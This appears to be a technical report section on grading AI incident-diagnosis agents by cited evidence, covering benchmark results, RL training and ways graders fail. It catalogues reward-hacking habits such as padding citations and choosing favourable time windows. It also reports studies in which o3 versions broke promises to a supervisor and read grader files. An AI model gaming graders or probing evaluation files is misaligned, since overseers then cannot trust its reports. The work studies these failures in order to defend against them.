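The most detailed training experiment comes from DataTrace, the data-pipeline benchmark by Kwok and colleagues. Its grader compares the items an agent opened with a reference set that connects the fault to the symptom, using three main measures:

```
evidence recall    = reference items the agent opened / all reference items
grounded accuracy  = share of all runs with the right cause
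                     and evidence recall of at least 0.5
unsupported rate   = share of correct answers with evidence recall below 0.5
```

An agent can reach the 0.5 threshold and still state false links. If the agent that gave the shop's false account had opened the restart record, the database load and the checkout log, its evidence recall would be 3/5. Its diagnosis would count as grounded under DataTrace's rule, although two of its four links are fabricated.

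Kwok and colleagues ran seven commercial models on 64 tasks, twice each:

| Model | Accuracy | Grounded accuracy | Unsupported rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 68.8% | 58.6% | 14.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 64.1% | 53.1% | 17.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 63.3% | 52.3% | 17.3% |
| GLM-5.2 | 49.2% | 39.8% | 19.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 41.4% | 34.4% | 17.0% |
| Grok 4.5 | 30.5% | 23.4% | 23.1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 19.5% | 16.4% | 16.0% |
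| Average | 48% | | 18% |

Accuracy varies more than threefold, but the unsupported rate stays between 15% and 23% and shows no clear trend. Its confidence intervals are wide and overlap, so the table does not show which model checks its answers best. All 75 unsupported answers came from tasks with an explicit error, whose text can reveal the cause.

The unsupported rate also depends heavily on the threshold of 0.5. When Kwok and colleagues recalculated it for 20,026 runs from their wider experiments, it was 31% with a threshold of 0.3, 41% with 0.5 and 70% with 0.6. The rise from 41% to 70% means more than a quarter of the correct answers rested on 50–60% of the reference evidence. Fault types ranked in much the same order at every threshold, so comparisons between them are more reliable than the rate itself.

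A fixed reference set can also penalize a sound investigation. Kwok and colleagues reconstructed the 64 tasks and looked for the shortest routes between symptom and cause. In 7 tasks, an agent that followed one of these routes could open fewer than half of the reference items, and the grader would then mark its correct answer as unsupported. Three of these tasks have several equally short routes. The other four have only one, but their reference sets combine evidence from several symptoms. The count covers tasks where the grader could be wrong, so it doesn't measure how often the grader was wrong, and it leaves out longer valid routes.

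A small pilot tested whether agents' answers depended on the evidence they opened. The researchers repeated 55 tasks with one model and blanked out the first reference item the agent reached. Of the 17 answers that had counted as grounded, only 2 changed. The agents may have found the same information elsewhere, but the result is a reason not to treat evidence recall as a measure of reasoning.

*CARE-3D* (2026), which trains models to answer questions about three-dimensional scenes, builds a similar test into the reward. The test compares the probability of the model's answer when the evidence is visible and when it is hidden, and the result has a weight of 0.2 in the reward. A run gets a flat −1 if its requests for evidence cannot be read or carried out. For incident reports, such a reward could discourage models from adding citations after they have reached a conclusion, though a model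 can rely heavily on a record and still misread it.

### What happened when the reward included evidence

Kwok and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B, an open model, with GRPO and the following reward:

```
reward = (w1 + w2 × evidence recall), if the root cause is right
         − w3, if the agent blames a planted decoy
```

This scheme gives credit only if the root cause is correct, with partial credit for evidence. The model made twelve attempts at each task, and the researchers chose tasks on which it often gave correct but unsupported answers. They compared the result with two forms of offline training, in which a model learns from a fixed set of recorded investigations. They then tested all versions on the same set of about 500 new cases.

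| Training | Accuracy | Unsupported rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.2% | 16.3% |
| Offline, imitating good investigations | – | 52.1% |
| Offline, weighting investigations by reward | 22.7% | 46.5% |
| GRPO with evidence in the reward | 36.7% | 5.4% |

In a batch of 500 questions, the untrained model would give about 146 correct answers, 24 of them unsupported. After GRPO, it would give about 184, 10 of them unsupported. This drop in unsupported answers therefore did not come from answering fewer questions. The share of correct answers that were unsupported fell by 4 to 18 percentage points (95% confidence interval).

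It is surprising that imitation failed, because the recorded investigations did open the right evidence. In a separate test, the same kind of training raised accuracy from 22.8% to 34.1%, but also the unsupported rate from 9.8% to 39.3%. Kwok and colleagues suggest that the model learned to give short, decisive answers without learning to check them. They then trained it on pairs of investigations with the same correct answer, only one of which had followed the evidence, but this did not help either.

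The comparison does not show that the evidence term caused the improvement. On one type of fault, a renamed column, the researchers also ran GRPO with a reward for correct answers alone. The unsupported rate fell from 62.2% to 29.2% with that reward, and to 20.8% when the reward also included evidence. About four fifths of the reduction thus came without any reward for evidence. At least for this fault, training on live tasks seems to have mattered more than the reward formula. Training also rewarded the quantity that the test measured, so agents may have improved partly by opening more items without understanding them better.

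GRPO also needs the attempts in a group to differ. On the tasks that were hardest for the model, all 60 correct answers in 36 groups were well supported, so the reward had no unsupported answers to discourage. On the renamed columns, 12 of 36 groups contained both supported and unsupported correct answers. Another model, Qwen2.5-14B, almost never opened enough evidence on these tasks, and two rounds of training barely changed its unsupported rate, from 27.6% to 26.3%. A team that trains on link verdicts should expect the same difficulty if every attempt at an incident contains the same false explanation.

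The gains were much smaller on the main set of 64 tasks. Training raised the accuracy of a stronger model, Qwen3.6-27B, from 58.6% to 60.6% and lowered its unsupported rate from 13.3% to 13.0%. Qwen3-30B got 5 of 128 runs right both before and after training, but the number of correct answers that were supported rose from 2 to 4.

In a longer run, the researchers kept choosing new tasks that targeted the model's current weaknesses. They also changed the reward to give credit for evidence even when the answer was wrong. The figures below are averages of three repeats, and round 1 is the untrained model.

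| Round | Accuracy | Unsupported rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.6% | 50.7% |
| 2 | 97.2% | 18.5% |
| 3 | 98.6% | 48.2% |
| 4 | 97.9% | 34.7% |
| 5 | 98.6% | 30.2% |
| 6 | 99.3% | 32.8% |

The unsupported rate fell by almost two thirds after one round of training, but most of that gain was lost in the next round. Accuracy barely changed meanwhile, so a team tracking only accuracy would have missed the reversal. Results also varied widely across the three repeats, especially in round 3.

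A variant of the procedure kept a newly trained model only if it scored higher for grounded answers than the best model so far. The average unsupported rate then fell from 32.8% to 11.3%, although one of the three repeats, which started at 15.8%, did not improve. A team that trains on link verdicts could apply the same rule, using a separate set of incidents and human-checked links to decide which version to keep.

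## How cited evidence can still be gamed

An agent trained on verdicts about causal links can learn to score well without giving a sound causal explanation, which researchers call reward hacking. The agent need not intend to cheat, because training reinforces any behavior that scores well. A team that uses the verdicts only to compare agents faces a similar but smaller risk when it picks the top scorer from many candidates.

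The table lists seven habits that could earn credit from a grader that checks citations.

| Habit | Why it pays | Sign that reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Citing everything | Some of the records will match what the grader expects | Dozens of citations for one link, most of them unexplained |
| Citing a real but unrelated anomaly | The record exists and differs from the healthy period | Nothing connects the record to the requests that failed |
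| Padding with trivial links | Every true link raises the share of supported links | The cause and the symptom stay connected without the link |
| Vague links | No measurement can contradict them | No component, number or time |
| Choosing a favourable time window | Over a short period, normal variation can look like a change | The change disappears when the window moves |
| Guessing first and citing afterwards | The guess tells the agent which records to look for | The agent never ran a query that could have disproved the guess |
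| Learning the habits of one injection tool | The same faults and timings recur | Scores fall on incidents from another tool |

### What models learn from a judge with a checklist

A short search found no study that trains an agent against a grader that checks every causal link against telemetry. The closest experiments use rubric-based reinforcement learning, in which a language model grades each answer against a list of written criteria and the reward depends on how many the answer meets. A list of causal links resembles such a list, but the judges in these experiments had no evidence beyond the answer itself.

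In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer medical and science questions. Some runs used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and others a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three frontier models not used in training graded the same answers for comparison. At regular intervals, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit and measured the share that all three frontier models rejected.

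| Judge used in training | New credit rejected, medical | New credit rejected, science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

On the untrained model's answers, GPT-4o-mini had wrongly credited only about 10% of all medical criteria and 20% of all science criteria. These shares aren't directly comparable with the table, which covers only newly credited criteria, but they suggest that training pushes a model toward answers that the judge wrongly credits. A test with planted links before training may therefore underestimate how often the judge will be wrong later. The team should repeat the test with reports from the partly trained agent.

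The judges made three kinds of mistake about equally often. They marked a criterion with several parts as met when the answer met only some of them, inferred something the answer did not state, or accepted an answer that matched the topic but not the exact claim. A judge of the shop's outage would make the second mistake if it took "database trouble slowed checkout" to mean that the connection pool was full. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions. Separate fields for the cause, the effect and the connection should reduce the first kind of mistake, because the agent has to support each part with its own query.

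Some problems remained even with a stronger judge. Judges that used the criteria preferred the trained model's answers, but judges that saw no criteria preferred the original model's. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, relevant and concise. Incident reports could get worse in the same way if they are scored on the number of supported links and not on whether an engineer can find the important one.

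The training judge's scores were little use as a warning. With the weak judge, they kept rising until the end of training or close to it, while the reference models' scores peaked earlier. On a separate medical test, the model lost a quarter of its gain between steps 200 and 450. A second judge from another model family should therefore regrade a fixed sample of reports throughout training. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) suggests further warning signs, including scores that diverge from human preferences and unusual correlations between criteria. In a link grader, one such sign would be a rise in supported links without a rise in complete paths.

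Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted flaws in a judge to see whether a small model would find them. The judge gave a bonus for one irrelevant feature, such as certain words, a fixed format or praise of the answer itself. The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight runs. On instruction-following tasks, this began around training step 116 for favoured words, 301 for format and 478 for self-praise.

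The model learned to exploit a flaw in the judge sooner when the rewarded feature already tended to accompany good answers. Extra links and citations also tend to accompany good root-cause accounts, so an agent might learn early to pad its accounts with them. Training with a flawed judge can leave a model worse than it was before training. On a health test, the model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training with the ordinary judge, and 36.1 after training with the judge that rewarded self-praise.

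### Citing everything and padding the path

An agent that attaches 40 charts to a causal link will probably include the right one. Kwok and colleagues saw a similar effect in agents that diagnose data pipelines. Agents with database tools but no tool for tracing dependencies opened 83% of the reference evidence, compared with 70% for agents with tools for reading code. The agents with database tools spent about three and a half times as much on queries, yet found the right cause in only 65% of runs, compared with 73% for the others.

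The grader can limit each causal link to a few citations and require the agent to say what each one shows. The limit should apply to the report, not the investigation, because a careful agent also has to open records that rule out other causes. An agent can still search everything and cite only the best matches, so the limit mainly saves the grader's time.

An agent can pad its report with links that are true but unnecessary, such as "The cache restart slowed some catalogue pages" in an explanation of failed checkouts. To catch padding, the grader can delete each link in turn and check whether the remaining links still connect the root cause to the symptom. If they do, the deleted link gets no credit. The grader should make an exception for branching paths, because deleting one of two joint causes may also leave an unbroken chain. The test would not catch an agent that splits one real step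 into three, so the grader should also merge links that rest on the same evidence.

### Twenty words and twenty characters

Cai and colleagues limit length directly in AIOps2025. To prevent keyword stuffing, their grader reads only the first 20 words of the agent's stated reason and the first 20 characters of each observation. Applied to two records from the shop, the second limit has this effect:

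```
written    db_pool_in_use{pool="shop-db"} = 50
read       db_pool_in_use{pool=

written    no database connection after 5000 ms
read       no database connecti
```

The first observation still matches because it keeps the metric's name, but it loses the pool's name and the reading of 50. If the expected phrase were "no database connection", the second observation would earn no credit, because the limit cuts the phrase off two letters before its end. An honest agent that begins with a time or an explanation could also lose credit for a correct observation. A trained agent would learn to put the keyword first.

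The 20-word limit still allows guessing. One matching phrase earns full marks for the fault type, and an answer can list ten two-word types, such as "pod failure" and "network delay", within the limit. If the accepted phrases include the name of each type, as they do in the published example, listing the ten most common two-word types would earn those marks in 245 of the 400 cases.

AIOps2025 also scores reports on both evidence coverage and brevity. If we apply the formulas to a single case, adding a sixth step loses 1.8 points for length, while matching an average piece of evidence adds 2.1 points. The sixth step therefore raises the expected score only if it has at least an 85% chance of matching expected evidence. This discourages padding, but it also penalises honest detail, such as a check that rules out the shop's payment provider, which makes the diagnosis more trustworthy but matches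 none of the expected evidence. Cai and colleagues do not report testing how well the limits prevent padding or how often they penalise sound reports.

A link grader could let the agent include a short, separate list of rejected explanations that isn't scored. It could also read structured fields in full, since the agent can stuff little into a field that accepts only one metric, one number and one time window.

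### Unrelated anomalies, vague links and chosen windows

The errors in the shop's email service are real and began shortly before the first failed checkout, so a report that names them as the cause would pass the tests for existence, change and order. The best protection is to require evidence from the failed requests, such as a span that shows them waiting for the email service. Experimenters can also plant harmless anomalies as decoys known to be unrelated to the failure.

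A model can avoid decoys without checking the evidence. When Kwok and colleagues trained a model to imitate good investigations, the share of runs that blamed a planted decoy fell from 7% to zero, but more of its correct answers lacked adequate support. The hardest anomalies to reject are side effects of the real fault, because they share its timing and sometimes its identifiers.

A vague causal link is hard to check against evidence because it fits many different failures. For example, "Database trouble affected checkout" would be true whether the database was slow, overloaded or out of connections. Topical matches like this made up 21% of the undeserved credit that Mahmoud and colleagues examined. A grader can require a numerical condition for each event, like those in RCA100's reference answers, and mark a link as undetermined if it has none.

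An agent could cite a condition that is almost always true, such as "at least one database connection was in use". The grader can catch this by checking whether the condition also held during the healthy period. Some links will still be imprecise because the telemetry is coarse, but the grader should accept this only where no finer measurement exists.

An agent can also make a weak claim look strong by choosing when to measure. Suppose the agent that blames garbage collection reports nine pauses in one minute of the outage and three in one minute before it, but the catalogue averaged five pauses a minute both before and during the outage. If an agent can choose among 20 independent windows, each with a 5% chance of showing a false change, it has a 64% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.95^20). Overlapping windows would lower this figure.

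Fixed windows would prevent such choices but could hide real events. The shop's memory stress lasted only 40 seconds, and an eight-minute average might barely show it. A better rule is to let the agent choose the window and have the grader compare it with every window of the same length in the healthy period. If one of those windows also had nine pauses, the reported increase is not evidence of a fault. A rare but harmless spike could still pass, so the link also needs evidence from the failed requests.

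### Error text that gives the cause away

The clearest measured example of a shortcut comes from a pilot for DataTrace. In one type of fault, someone renames a column in an early table, a later step fails, and its error message names the missing column. GPT-5 identified the root cause in every case but opened only 37% of the reference evidence on average. Under the benchmark's threshold, 92% of its answers lacked adequate support.

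Kwok and colleagues ran two controls on other sets of tasks. When they hid the detailed logs but kept the precise symptom description, GPT-5's accuracy barely changed, from 43% to 42%. When they also replaced the description with a general one, GPT-5 mini's accuracy fell from 35% to 10%, and its correct but unsupported answers fell from 15% of runs to none. The second control had only 20 runs per condition, but together the results suggest that the symptom description provided much of the clue.

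The main benchmark shows the same pattern. Every correct answer there that lacked enough evidence involved an explicit error. All 105 correct answers about silent faults, where a value was wrong but nothing reported an error, had enough evidence.

It is reasonable for an engineer to use a helpful error message, and an agent that correctly names the cause from one has made a correct diagnosis. But a high score on such incidents does not show that the agent can trace a failure without that help. A team can start each investigation with a neutral alert, such as "18% of checkouts are failing", and report results separately for incidents where the faulty component is named in the first message.

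Hiding more evidence can backfire. In another test with renamed columns, the researchers hid the code that contained the fault. Accuracy fell from 100% to 62.5%, and the share of correct answers that were unsupported rose from 37.5% to 100%. Hiding the code removed some of the evidence needed to support a correct answer, but the shortcut remained available because the renamed column was still visible elsewhere.

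### Guessing first and citing afterwards

Once an agent has guessed the cause, a form that requires citations gives it a reason to search for records that fit the guess. The form can also encourage the agent to invent entries. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (Manivannan and Alharthi, 2026) warns that a language model with evidence for six of ten required fields will still fill in all ten. Every field in a link report should therefore accept "unknown".

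Training may also push models to cite. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) tests this by comparing versions of the same models from successive training stages, using questions that include some with no correct citation. If models invent citations only because they cannot find the right source, the rate of invention should depend on how hard the source is to find. If training rewards answers that merely look supported, the rate should also rise from one stage to the next. A grader that opens every citation removes the reward for inventing a record, but an agent can still earn credit by misrepresenting a real one.

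Whether the agent looked for evidence that could have proved it wrong is a better sign of guessing than the order of its queries. Query order is a weak sign because good engineers also form a theory early and then test it. The agent that blamed garbage collection could have checked the length of the pauses with one query. A grader can require one such test for each disputed link, with the expected result written down before the agent runs the query. An agent that already has the answer can choose a test it is sure to pass, so the grader should also add a test of its own.

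A successful repair does not prove understanding either. Kwok and colleagues applied a few standard patches to 53 faulty pipelines without diagnosing the faults. At least one patch restored the expected output in 51% of the pipelines, but the patches targeted the faulty object in only 6%.

### Learning the injection tool

Injected incidents can share patterns unrelated to diagnosis. For example, RCAEval injects faults into a short list of services, and RCABench follows a fixed recording schedule. An agent that learned that schedule could tell when the fault occurred without reading any telemetry.

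Cai and colleagues randomly vary the duration, strength and target of their injected faults within fixed ranges. This makes individual guesses harder, but an agent can still learn the ranges and the list of fault types. A stronger test uses an application and an injection tool that the agent never saw in training. The team should also check how well simple scripts score without investigating. In DataTrace, scripts that blamed the symptom, followed the dependencies or chose at random found the right location in at most 11% of tasks. Low scores from such scripts rule out only simple shortcuts, since a trained model may find subtler ones.

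Even a well-varied set of injected faults can differ from real incidents. Kwok and colleagues tested three models on injected faults and on about 40 incidents based on problems that database users had reported:

| Model | Correct on injected faults | Correct on real incidents |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 68.8% | 97.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 41.4% | 5.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 19.5% | 0% |

The models ranked in the same order, but their scores on injected faults did not predict their scores on real incidents well. The real incidents involved different kinds of fault, so this does not show that any model had learned patterns specific to the fault-injection tool. In an earlier comparison, almost all the real faults were queries that ran without errors but did not match the question asked. Real microservice outages also differ from injected ones because they can have several causes, come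 and go, or build up slowly. Before relying on a trained agent, a team should test it on past outages whose causes its engineers have confirmed.

### Models that side with their grader

Besides learning particular tricks, a model may learn to infer what its grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking and measures it in versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run. The run focused on capabilities and included no safety training.

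A model that aims to please the grader is hard to tell apart from one that aims to do the task well, because both behave alike as long as the grader rewards good work. The researchers therefore trained two copies of each version on invented articles and papers in which the grader and OpenAI's leadership had conflicting preferences. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means, while the leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. In the test, a model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a restricted tool, but could finish the task only by using it.

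The accompanying paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports how often the models broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewarded completion | Believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Preferences about coding style showed a similar trend across 14 tests, though its strength varied. The models increasingly sided with the grader, while their preferences among other authorities changed comparatively little. A separate model that had learned to cheat on tests was also more sensitive to the grader's supposed preferences than the original model, with a gap of 86 points compared with 33.

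These experiments involved coding and honesty, and o3 is no longer a current model, so the figures are weak evidence of how often an incident agent would behave this way. They do suggest that an agent might cite evidence carefully because it expects a check, and take less care during a real outage when nobody grades its report. Link scores alone cannot reveal this risk. An evaluator can easily test for it by telling the agent that nobody will check its citations, but Højmark and colleagues found that models sometimes recognise such prompts as tests and adjust their answers.

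Varying the checks can make it harder for an agent to tailor its reports to them. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes Rubric Dropout, which leaves out a random selection of criteria at each training step. A link grader could similarly vary which rival causes it investigates, while always checking that the cited records exist. *RubricArmor*'s own method repairs weaknesses in the criteria before training begins.

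### Protecting the evidence

In tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, Højmark and colleagues found that some versions of o3 searched for the grader's files and read them in up to a third of runs. The team should therefore store the reference path and the grader's code with the grading copy of the telemetry, on a system the agent cannot reach. It should also record every attempt to open them, because an agent's score does not reveal whether it looked for the answers.

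Text in telemetry may also be written to influence the judge, so the judge should treat all such text as data to examine and never as instructions to follow. Manivannan and Alharthi recommend separating system-generated fields, such as times and account identifiers, from text that outsiders can supply. Code should match records using only the system-generated fields, and the software should limit the length of outsider-supplied text and clearly mark it as untrusted before a model reads it. Their prototype, which investigates intrusions into cloud accounts, groups events using only system-generated fields but does not implement the other measures, so it provides no evidence of how well the full defence works.

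A link grader can process much of the telemetry in code, without showing any free text to a model. To check whether the shop's connection pool was full, the model needs the reading, the time and the number of waiting requests, but not the log messages themselves. When a check depends on the wording of a message, the model should have read-only tools and a fixed set of possible verdicts. This limits what misleading text can make the model do, but the model can still return the wrong verdict.

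The grader can catch such errors by comparing independent sources. If the pool metric shows 50 connections in use, the checkout spans should show requests waiting, and the database should report 50 open connections from the shop. A false or damaged record in one source would then conflict with the others. Agreement is much weaker evidence when the figures come from the same place, such as the checkout log and a chart that counts timeouts from that log. The grader should know which program recorded each measurement, and should send a causal link to a person for review when independent sources disagree.
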